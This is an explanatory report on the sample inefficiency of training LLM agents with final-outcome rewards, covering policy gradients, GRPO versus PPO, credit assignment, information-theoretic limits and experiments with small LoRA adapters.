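# Sample inefficiency of outcome-based reinforcement learning for LLM agents

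## How language-model agents are trained on final results

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task step by step. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a command or a web search, and an environment executes it and returns a text reply, which the model reads before acting again. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts rather than from examples of correct behavior. Often, each attempt gets only one score, at the end, for whether the task succeeded. This training can require a great many attempts, and how much the single final score contributes to that number is an open question.

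In early reinforcement learning for language models, each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). An agent instead makes a series of decisions in an environment it sees only in part. Its attempts are also far longer. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a written solution to a math problem runs from about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to 30,000 or more, while an agent's attempt typically spans 10 to over 100 exchanges and often reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

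### One attempt at a household task

A rollout, also called a trajectory or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, including all the agent's text and actions and the environment's responses. A turn is one exchange within the rollout, in which the agent acts and the environment responds.

The task "put a hot apple in fridge" comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) prints an eight-turn solution, which serves as an example in the agent's prompt. The agent starts in a kitchen with a list of the furniture around it, and writes down a plan to find an apple, heat it in the microwave and put it in the fridge. A fridge is a likely place for an apple, so the agent goes there first (turn 1). It opens the door and sees a cup and an egg, but no apple (turn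 2). It then goes to the dining table, where it sees an apple (turn 3). It picks up the apple (turn 4), goes to the microwave (turn 5), heats the apple (turn 6), returns to the open fridge (turn 7) and puts the apple inside (turn 8).

The agent has now met the goal, so under final-result training it receives an outcome reward of 1 for this rollout. An outcome reward is a score the agent receives once, at the end of a rollout, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent had stored the apple cold or reached the turn limit (often 50 in ALFWorld), the reward would have been 0.

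A rollout that scores 0 can still contain correct steps, as a failed attempt in the same paper shows. The task was to put a hot tomato in the garbage can. The agent found a tomato on the first countertop it visited and picked it up. It then tried to turn on one stove burner after another, but got the reply that nothing happened. After that it cycled through commands to "check" the stove, the microwave and the oven, which had no effect. It never gave the one command that would have worked, which was to heat the tomato with the microwave. In another attempt at the same task, an agent gave that command and succeeded.

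Rollouts collected for training look much the same. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld. At every turn, the prompt restates the task, the latest observations and actions, and the currently possible commands. The model reasons in writing and then names one command, and only the command goes to the environment. The training update, however, adjusts the probability of every token the model wrote, including the reasoning.

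### From a reward to an update

Most of these training methods are policy-gradient methods. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. During training, the model attempts tasks, and the method makes the sampled actions more likely if a high reward followed and less likely if a low one did.

The formula starts from the quantity to maximize, the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds, averaged over the training tasks. Nobody can sum over all possible rollouts to find out how J changes with θ. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. The probability of a rollout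 is a product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. What remains is an average over rollouts that the model can actually produce:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gives to action aₜ after history hₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The trainer needs only the rollouts and their scores, not knowledge of how kitchens work. R(τ) is outside the sum, so the same number multiplies every action's contribution in the rollout.

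In this basic form, known as REINFORCE, a rollout with reward 0 contributes nothing to the update. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the model's average reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. If the model normally succeeds a quarter of the time, a success has an advantage of +0.75 and a failure has an advantage of −0.25, so failures now push the model away from what it did. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected update unchanged, and a good one makes the update much less noisy.

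### GRPO and the group average

The two dominant methods in this field differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict the remaining reward from the rollout so far. If the prediction rises after the agent picks up the apple, that action can receive its own credit long before the final score arrives.

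*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping the critic, or value model. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make accurate predictions at every token when usually only the last token has a score. Shen and colleagues add that sparse or 0-or-1 rewards can make the critic's estimates noisy enough to destabilize training.

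GRPO replaces the prediction with a direct comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two rollouts out of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update.

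The group average can replace a value model at the start of a task, where both estimate the expected final reward. The best prediction at that point is the model's pass rate on the task, which the share of successes in a group approximates. After the first turn, the group average no longer works as a substitute, because it doesn't estimate the chance of success from a later point, such as when the agent is already holding the apple.

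*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO reduces the number of models held in memory from three to two, but often uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which is practical when an answer is a page of algebra. Groups tend to be smaller for agents. In their GRPO runs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Liang and colleagues used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each per iteration, for a total of 19,200 rollouts over 150 iterations.

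### Kinds of reward and kinds of efficiency

A dense reward gives scores during a rollout, at turns, steps or tokens. The opposite is a sparse reward, and the outcome reward is the most extreme kind. In the apple task, a dense scheme might give the agent a small score when it first holds an apple and a little more when the apple is hot. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, attach such a score to the last token of each action, where the environment executes the command.

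A process reward is a dense reward based on the quality of an intermediate step, such as whether it was sensible to look in the fridge first. *DeepSeekMath* tested process rewards as well as outcome rewards. A separate model scored each reasoning step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that ended at or after that token. Different parts of one answer could therefore receive different credit.

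The distinction between sparse and dense rewards is not always clear in practice. Liang and colleagues describe their rewards as terminal, and the agent earns 10 points for success at the end, but it also loses 0.1 points for every invalid action. This penalty discourages malformed commands but doesn't indicate whether a valid command helped.

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per rollout collected, while compute efficiency is how much it improves per unit of computation. The two can come apart, as Liang and colleagues' own method, SAPO, illustrates. SAPO reads its value estimates out of the policy model instead of training a separate critic. Averaged over their experiments, it cut peak memory by 24.8% and the time per iteration by 23.1% compared with PPO, at about the same success rate and from the same number of rollouts. That is a gain in compute efficiency only. GRPO, with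 an equal number of rollouts, generally learned more slowly on ALFWorld than either of them, which is a difference in sample efficiency. All of these runs relied on a final score to indicate success, so the reward alone does not determine how many rollouts a model needs; the method that turns it into advantages matters too. (Part of the gap may have another cause, since GRPO spent its 128 rollouts on 16 tasks whereas SAPO ran one rollout per task.)

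### The test environments

Six environments recur in research on this question:

- ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, introduced, has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere.
- TextWorld, the subject of *TextWorld* (2018), generates text-based games, and researchers can set the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest.
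- WebShop, from *WebShop* (2022), imitates an online store in which the agent must buy a product that matches a written instruction.
- MiniHack is a toolkit for building small game levels, such as a room that the agent has to cross, out of the dungeon game NetHack.
- SWE-Gym provides real programming tasks, including bug fixes and new features, for training software agents.
- SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and uses each project's tests to check the agent's repair.

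Tasks with the same benchmark name can differ in difficulty. Liang and colleagues give their ALFWorld agent a list of possible commands at every turn, while Wang and Ammanabrolu withhold the list, so their agent must also discover which commands exist. The two papers' ALFWorld success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### The claim

Muhtar, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complementary RL* that agents learn sample-inefficiently from outcome rewards because these rewards "provide no explicit signal for why a trajectory succeeded or failed". As a result, they say, training makes little use of the procedural information in the rollouts (effective behaviors, failures that an agent could recover from, and critical decision points).

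The tomato attempt contains examples of each. The agent searched well at the start, it could have easily fixed its trouble with the burners within a few steps, and choosing the stove over the microwave decided the outcome. The transcript records all of this, but the reward is only the number 0.

Few dispute that a reward of 0 or 1 contains no explanation of the result. Zhang starts from the same premise in a review of 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in a rollout caused its result. This premise alone does not show that learning is slow. Over many rollouts, a policy gradient can favor actions that occur more often in successes than in failures, even without information about why they help. The practical question is how many rollouts that takes. Muhtar and colleagues also propose a remedy, a second model that distills lessons from past rollouts, so their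 diagnosis needs support from work that does not depend on that remedy.

The indirect evidence consists of estimates of how much information a final score carries, results from learning theory, and measurements of how many rollouts in a training run contribute to an update. More direct tests come from controlled experiments that compare final rewards with denser rewards or with training on the text of rollouts, and from large training runs that used only final rewards.

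## What a final score tells the training update and what it leaves out

Muhtar and colleagues' diagnosis is correct for any single rollout, because one final score cannot show which turns mattered. We can also work out from the update rule what comparing many rollouts can reveal, and how many rollouts that takes.

### One number for every token

*PBSD* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for search agents, points out that GRPO applies a single advantage to every turn of a long rollout. In the group of eight rollouts with two successes, the advantage was +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. These values depend only on how many of the eight succeeded. If only one had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if four had, each would have received +1.00.

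The same multiplier does not change every token's probability equally. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the squared size of a token's gradient as 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where π(y) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With only two candidate tokens, the gradient is about 50 times smaller for a token with a probability of 0.99 than for one with 0.5. A success therefore hardly changes the probability of a predictable token, such as the closing bracket of a command. It mostly affects tokens chosen where the model was undecided, whether or not they helped.

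Reusing a batch for several updates also creates differences between tokens, because GRPO then scales each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subject to clipping. On fresh rollouts, all the ratios equal 1, so every step gets the same multiplier. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

### Sound turns in failures and wasted turns in successes

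Suppose one of the six failures comes from a coding agent that worked for 20 turns. In the first 19, the agent reproduced a bug, found the faulty function, repaired it and saw the tests pass. In turn 20, it ran a cleanup command that discarded its edits, and submitted the unchanged code. The reward is 0, so the update lowers the probability of the actions in all 20 turns, using the same advantage of −0.58 for each. Suppose also that in one of the two successes, the agent opened four irrelevant files and ran the same search three times before it found the bug. The update raises the probability of those unnecessary steps, using the same advantage of +1.73 as for the repair.

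Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a piece of a successful rollout raises the chance of success. One of their tasks was SearchQA, in which an agent answers questions by searching a collection of texts. They picked random segments, 2.4 turns long on average, from successful rollouts on questions that the model usually failed. They then restored the situation just before and just after each segment and let the model finish the task eight times from each point. The success rate was higher after the segment in only 19.5% of cases, yet plain GRPO gives every one of these segments the same positive advantage. (Eight attempts are a coarse measure, so some segments with a small benefit probably showed none.)

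They also had other language models read the successful and failed rollouts and propose which segment had made the difference. Depending on the model, 58.5% to 72.4% of the proposed segments showed a rise, even though they were shorter. The rollout text therefore contained clues, missing from the score, about which turns were decisive.

### What many rollouts can show

Suppose that at some point in a task the agent chooses between two commands, x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p. Its chance of eventual success is qₓ after x and q_y after y. Let z be the number inside the model that sets how strongly it prefers x. A small increase in z changes log p at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p. The expected update to z is therefore

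p · qₓ · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · q_y · p = p(1 − p)(qₓ − q_y)

The expected update makes x more likely if it is the better command and is zero if the two commands are equally good. Likewise, failures make the coding agent's 19 sound turns less likely and successes make them more likely, with a net increase on average for any turn that raises the chance of success. A harmless detour becomes neither more nor less likely on average, so the reward doesn't train the agent to avoid it. Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the expected update, because the terms it adds, −b · p(1 − p) and +b · (1 − p)p, sum to zero.

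This comparison measures causal effects, not just correlations, because the model's own sampling works like a randomized experiment in which, given the history, the choice between x and y depends only on chance. Zhang constructs an example without this randomness, where a condition that never appears in the text determines the agent's action and every attempt succeeds. The records are then equally consistent with the action helping and with it hurting. Training on the model's own fresh rollouts avoids this problem, but only for actions the model sometimes takes, since the expected update is 0 when p is 0.

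So final scores contain evidence about which choices help, but not about why they help. Enough rollouts of the tomato task would make the agent prefer the microwave to the stove, even though no reward indicates that the burners cannot heat food.

GRPO follows the average update only approximately because its group mean includes the rollout's own reward. Li and colleagues consider the resulting bias negligible, and it shrinks in proportion to the group size. The leave-one-out baseline, which *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) presents alongside GRPO's, avoids this bias by averaging only the other rollouts' rewards.

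Drawing more samples reduces the noise in an update but does not change the direction of the average update, a distinction made in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026). Relative to supervised training on correct answers, the average policy gradient weights each task by its current pass rate, so a task with a 2% pass rate counts one twenty-fifth as much as one with 50%. Osband tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a learner that was told only whether its guess was right. Drawing more guesses per image reduced the error only down to the level that this weighting allows. GRPO partly offsets the weighting by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of rare successes.

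*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a case in which the averaging may have failed. The paper uses a multi-turn form of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with access to tools. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully.

The paper traces this to the sum of the advantages on all tool-call tokens. Within a group, the sum is negative exactly when failures contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successes, and this gap widened as performance declined. Retries make the problem worse because the model tends to call a tool again after an error, which makes failed rollouts longer. Every recovery attempt in a failed rollout gets the same negative advantage, even if it works. The training also averaged over tokens instead of rollouts, which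 gives long failures more weight. That weighting alone turned the sum from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

A negative sum does not prove that the expected update discourages good tool calls. Once a rollout is likely to fail, every later action, good or bad, tends to have a negative advantage, and by the calculation above this shared penalty cancels out over enough samples. But long histories rarely repeat exactly, so a group of eight usually contains only one sample from each late situation, with no others to offset the penalty. The paper's remedy keeps the average advantage of tool-call tokens from falling below zero and makes two other changes. It raised average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.6 percentage points, which supports the explanation, though the other two changes may have contributed to the gain.

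### The price of averaging

The number of rollouts that such a comparison takes depends on how much the choice matters. Suppose a choice raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, and that n rollouts contain it and n do not. The standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates is

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n) = √(0.4975 / n)

For the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.025, so n = 0.4975 / 0.000625 = 796. The comparison needs about 800 rollouts with the choice and 800 without it. The better option then comes out ahead about 98% of the time.

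The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in success rates. A choice that raises success from 50% to 75% needs only 28 rollouts with the choice and 28 without it, while one that raises it from 50% to 50.5% needs about 80,000 of each. Rare choices also require more rollouts. If the model makes the choice that adds 5 points in only one rollout out of ten, the total rises from 1,600 to about 4,400. For comparison, Liang and colleagues' entire GRPO runs on ALFWorld used 19,200 rollouts. An accurate score for the choice itself would have shown the difference after one rollout with the choice and one without it.

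These figures describe one choice in isolation and are not a formal lower bound on training. They are too pessimistic in that training takes a small step after each batch, without first establishing which choice is better, and the errors of many steps partly cancel. Each rollout also tests every choice in it at once, and because all situations share the model's parameters, evidence from one kitchen carries over to another. But the figures are also too optimistic, because they assume that the same choice keeps coming up with the same effect. The agent's later behavior changes during training, which changes the value of its earlier actions.

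### Why longer rollouts give noisier updates

All the choices in a rollout share one score, so each adds noise to the estimate for the others. The final score multiplies the sum of the gradient terms ∇ log π over all steps, and Li and colleagues trace the noise to this sum. Each term has mean zero given the history, so terms from different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. The sum therefore behaves like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps.

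*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) estimates this effect for agents. It assumes that the final reward correlates only weakly with any single action and that all turns have gradient terms of similar size. Under these assumptions, the variance of the update grows about linearly with the number of turns. Going from 5 turns to 50 would raise the variance tenfold and the typical error about threefold. If the true gradient stayed the same size, training would need ten times as many rollouts to bring the noise back down. But additional turns that matter also add to the true gradient, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine how much sample efficiency is lost.

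*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) claims that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. This cannot happen when the return is either 0 or 1, because its variance then never exceeds 0.25. Such returns are still affected by the paper's other source of noise, which is that rare actions have larger gradient terms than common ones. A single unlucky failure after a rare action can therefore distort an update.

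An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that part of this noise comes from the estimator rather than the reward. They kept the rewards and changed only the baseline, giving each token position its own weighted average of the group's rewards, with more weight on rollouts that had larger accumulated gradients. Groups of 4 rollouts then performed as well as groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens, both in single-turn reasoning and in reasoning with tools.

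### What a value model could add

A value model like PPO's could give different turns different credit. Suppose that in the coding agent's failed rollout, an accurate value model predicts a 0.25 chance of success at the start, 0.90 after turn 19, and 0 after turn 20. If each turn's advantage is the change in the prediction, the 19 sound turns get a combined +0.65, and turn 20, which caused the failure, gets −0.90. The total is still −0.25, the final reward of 0 minus the starting prediction.

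PPO implementations usually blend this calculation with a simpler one, using a setting called λ. At λ = 0, each turn's advantage is the change in the prediction, as above. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction before the turn, so every sound turn in the coding example would again have a negative advantage, from −0.25 at turn 1 to −0.90 at turn 20. According to Shen and colleagues, low values of λ reduce noise but introduce bias from the value model's errors, which λ = 1 avoids.

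*SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for dialogue, compares the variance of PPO and GRPO. PPO's variance grows with the number of turns, as long as the average noise per turn does not vanish. GRPO has an extra term at each turn for the mismatch between its single group average and the right baseline for that point in the dialogue, and these terms add up. Relative to PPO's variance, this extra noise can grow, stay constant or shrink as dialogues get longer.

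GRPO gives up these benefits mainly to save memory and computation. Shen and colleagues estimate that a value model roughly doubles both. A value model learns from the same final scores, so it adds no new information about the task. It summarizes the results of earlier rollouts, and it can mislead the update until it has been trained on enough of them. Lafuente-Mercado adds that a value model is not strictly necessary, since methods without one already compete well in published results.

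### Why error messages are never training targets

A rollout also contains the environment's replies, such as file listings, search results and error messages. Standard training leaves these out of the loss, the quantity from which the trainer computes the update. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to use a search engine, does this with a mask that is 1 for every token the model wrote and 0 for every retrieved token. Only tokens with a 1 enter the PPO or GRPO formula. Wang and Ammanabrolu do the same in their text games.

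The mask matches the policy-gradient formula, which contains no terms for the environment's replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that without the mask a trainer reinforces or suppresses text the model had no control over. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, raises the concern that unmasked training would reward the model for memorizing the contents of particular tables.

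*ZeroSearch* (2025) tested the mask with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on seven question-answering datasets. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and the reward during training also fell substantially without it. Without the mask, the trainer treats replies as the model's own actions, making them more likely after successes and less likely after failures. The result does not rule out training the model to predict replies through a separate objective.

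The model still sees the masked replies, so they can influence what it does next. When the agent in the tomato task turned on a burner and read that nothing happened, that reply became part of the history for its next command. Over many rollouts, training can make useful responses to such a message more likely, but no part of the update directly teaches the model to predict that turning on the burner will do nothing.

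The same convention is common in supervised training on recorded rollouts. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, in which the terminal's replies made up about 45% of the tokens. After training on the actions alone, the models predicted those replies worse than before.

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on command-line tasks with a final reward of 0 or 1. Its success rate on 100 held-out tasks rose from 34.2% to 54.9%, but its ability to predict the terminal's replies barely changed. They measured this ability on rollouts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

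## Estimates of how much information a final score carries

In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so a surprising event carries more information than an expected one. By this measure, a 0-or-1 reward carries at most 1 bit on average, however long the rollout. Several estimates of training efficiency start from this limit, which is correct but does not determine how fast a model learns.

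### One reward in bits

Suppose the model's pass rate on a task is p. A success then carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average per rollout, which is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Supervised training shows the model the correct answer instead of a score. The answer carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. If a task has exactly one correct answer, p is also the pass rate, so the information in the answer can be compared directly with the information in a final score.

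| Pass rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per reward | Bits in the revealed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 9.97 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the revealed answer carries nearly 900 times as much information as a reward does on average. Rewards also carry little information when the model almost always succeeds, since H(0.999) equals H(0.001).

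On average, the reward never carries more information than the correct answer, although the formulas seem to favor the reward above a pass rate of 0.5. At 0.75, for instance, H(p) is 0.81 bits and −log₂ p is only 0.42. But H(p) is an average over both outcomes, while −log₂ p covers only the case in which the model's favorite answer is right. A fair comparison averages both. If a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these probabilities are accurate, revealing the correct answer carries 1.49 bits on average, while sampling one answer and learning only whether it is right carries 0.91. With just two candidates the amounts are equal, because ruling out one answer identifies the other.

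Agent tasks usually have many successful rollouts, so a demonstration shows one solution among many. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that reviews a debate among researchers and works out the bounds in a toy model, calculates that a demonstration carries log₂(1/α) bits about how to succeed, where α is the probability that a rollout by the current model succeeds. This amount does not depend on the demonstration's length. If α is 0.001, a successful 50-turn rollout carries about 10 such bits, and the rest of its content concerns wording and other incidental detail. The advantage over rewards also disappears if the trainer has to find the demonstration by sampling, because that takes about 1,000 rollouts and brings the yield back to roughly 0.01 bits per rollout.

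### Why a longer rollout does not raise the ceiling

A single reward changes millions or billions of parameters, so the update might seem to contain far more than one bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company, explains why it does not. In REINFORCE, the update from one rollout is G = S · A, the summed gradient terms S multiplied by the advantage A. The trainer can compute S from the model and the rollout before anyone scores it, so S contains nothing about the unknown reward function R. Whatever G contains about R must come from A. The data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it, then gives

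I(G; R) ≤ I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A)

where I(G; R) is the number of bits that the update carries about the reward function, given the training history. If the advantage can take only two values, H(A) is at most 1 bit. S determines which parameters move and in what proportion, but only A depends on whether the rollout succeeded.

The proof assumes that a rollout without its score contains no information about what earns a reward. This is reasonable for a math solution that the model writes alone, but less so for an agent. When the agent in the tomato task turned on a burner and nothing happened, the reply was a clue that the stove was the wrong tool. For agents, the one-bit ceiling therefore applies only to the information that the score adds to the transcript, which can itself contain much more. Thinking Machines Lab similarly cautions that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since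 an algorithm that trains the model to predict its observations could learn more from each episode.

Susan Zhang, one of the researchers in the debate, pointed out that the limit comes from the choice to give one binary score per rollout. *sft v rl* shows that T binary scores within a rollout can carry up to T bits. They reach that maximum only if each score is as unpredictable as a coin toss given the others.

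Sampling a group of K rollouts raises the maximum to K bits, but the actual amount can be much lower. If only one final answer is correct, repeated answers add no information. A group with M different answers then carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits, because either one of the M answers is right or none is. Eight different answers carry at most 3.17 bits, and only 0.09 bits if the correct answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 possibilities.

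### Estimates for whole training runs

Thinking Machines Lab applied the figure of one bit per sample to its own training on MATH, a collection of competition problems. About 10,000 problems with 32 samples each give 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. It did the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. That run had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question, which gives 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

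Both totals are based on a full bit per rollout, which would require a pass rate of 50% throughout. At a constant pass rate of 10%, the MATH total would fall to about 150,000 bits. By the article's estimate, supervised training text carries around 1 bit per token, so a supervised example of a few thousand tokens would contain as many bits as a few thousand rewards.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares final rewards with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries up to about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model's predictions can reduce it to about 3. As a rough check, the essay assumes GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives about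 3 bits of model storage per token.

The essay then estimates the length of a reasoning rollout from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard math competition; a later version of the model used about 23,000. One reward per rollout of that length gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents, the essay starts from tests in which OpenAI's o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output. The essay's guess that about 1 million of these were output gives less than 1 bit per million tokens generated. A million output tokens is at least twice the usual length in Zhang's survey, so the agent figure describes an unusually long task.

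These ratios concern compute efficiency more than sample efficiency. Making a rollout ten times longer cuts the bits per token by a factor of ten, but the ceiling per rollout is still 1 bit. Each bit therefore takes more compute to obtain as tasks grow longer. The number of rollouts a task needs depends on how many choices it involves and how much each one matters, so these estimates don't show that a long task needs more rollouts than a short one.

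The pass rate also affects how much computation each bit takes. A model that picks its next token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is right on average once in 100,000 attempts. A reward then carries about 0.0002 bits per attempt, while seeing the correct token carries 16.6 bits. If each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, a model that starts from such a low rate spends most of its training in a range where rewards carry almost no information. Updates in this range are also erratic because many batches contain no successes. At a pass rate of 0.001, a batch of 128 rollouts has a 12% chance of containing one.

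However, each tenfold increase in the pass rate probably does not take the same amount of computation. Scaling laws, the empirical rules that relate computation to performance, describe how prediction loss falls and do not directly predict pass rates. For a model that already does well, the error rate may be the better measure, in which case raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% could take as much computation as raising it from 0% to 90%. Developers also rarely begin reinforcement learning with a random model. Pretraining first raises the pass rate, and developers can then select tasks of suitable difficulty. At any pass rate between 10% and 90%, a reward carries at least 0.47 bits of information.

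### Testing the estimates with tiny adapters

If a training run supplies so few bits, the resulting change to the model should fit into very little storage. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Their thickness is the rank r, so a weight matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs gets r(d₁ + d₂) trainable parameters. At rank 1, the minimum, Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters instead of 8 billion.

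*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information LoRA adapters can store by training them on random token sequences, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing them. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter for Llama could store about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the estimate for the MATH run.

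The prediction held in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all of Llama's weights. With Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set of math problems, training progressed almost identically whether it updated adapters of different ranks or all the weights. In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

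*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that multiplies a few trainable numbers by fixed random matrices and can share the same numbers across all layers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, changing only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

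Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. For a second set of runs, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's scores from earlier work. That model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. But the gains on harder problems were large. Averaged over six math benchmarks, training 196 parameters raised accuracy from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for training every weight.

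These results confirm that final rewards can produce a large improvement through a very small change to the model, but they do not show that the change is small because the rewards carry too few bits. The adapter's 13 parameters hold 208 bits, while the GSM8K training used 90,000 rollouts (7,500 problems with 4 samples each over three passes). At up to one bit per rollout, the rewards could have supplied about 430 times as many bits as the adapter could hold, and therefore far more than the solution required.

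A more likely reason is that the model already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may only have had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Consistent with this, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The comparison with supervised training is also confounded. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, so part of the larger update may have gone into imitating an unfamiliar style.

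*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested the link between bits and adapter size more directly. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with a final reward, a score for every reasoning step, or a larger model's score for every token. Rank 1 matched full training within the noise under all three. With the final reward, for example, accuracy was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full training. If the number of bits determined the adapter size needed, the denser rewards should have needed a higher rank.

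Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity argument, but the test was too small to do so. Each run had 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. Even at one bit per token, that is close to the 2.3 million bits of capacity that Tan and colleagues measured for a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size, so the densest reward would barely have filled the smallest adapter. The evaluation also used only 100 problems, too few to detect differences of less than about 5 percentage points. The experiment does show that matching full training with a rank-1 adapter is not evidence that a reward is sparse.

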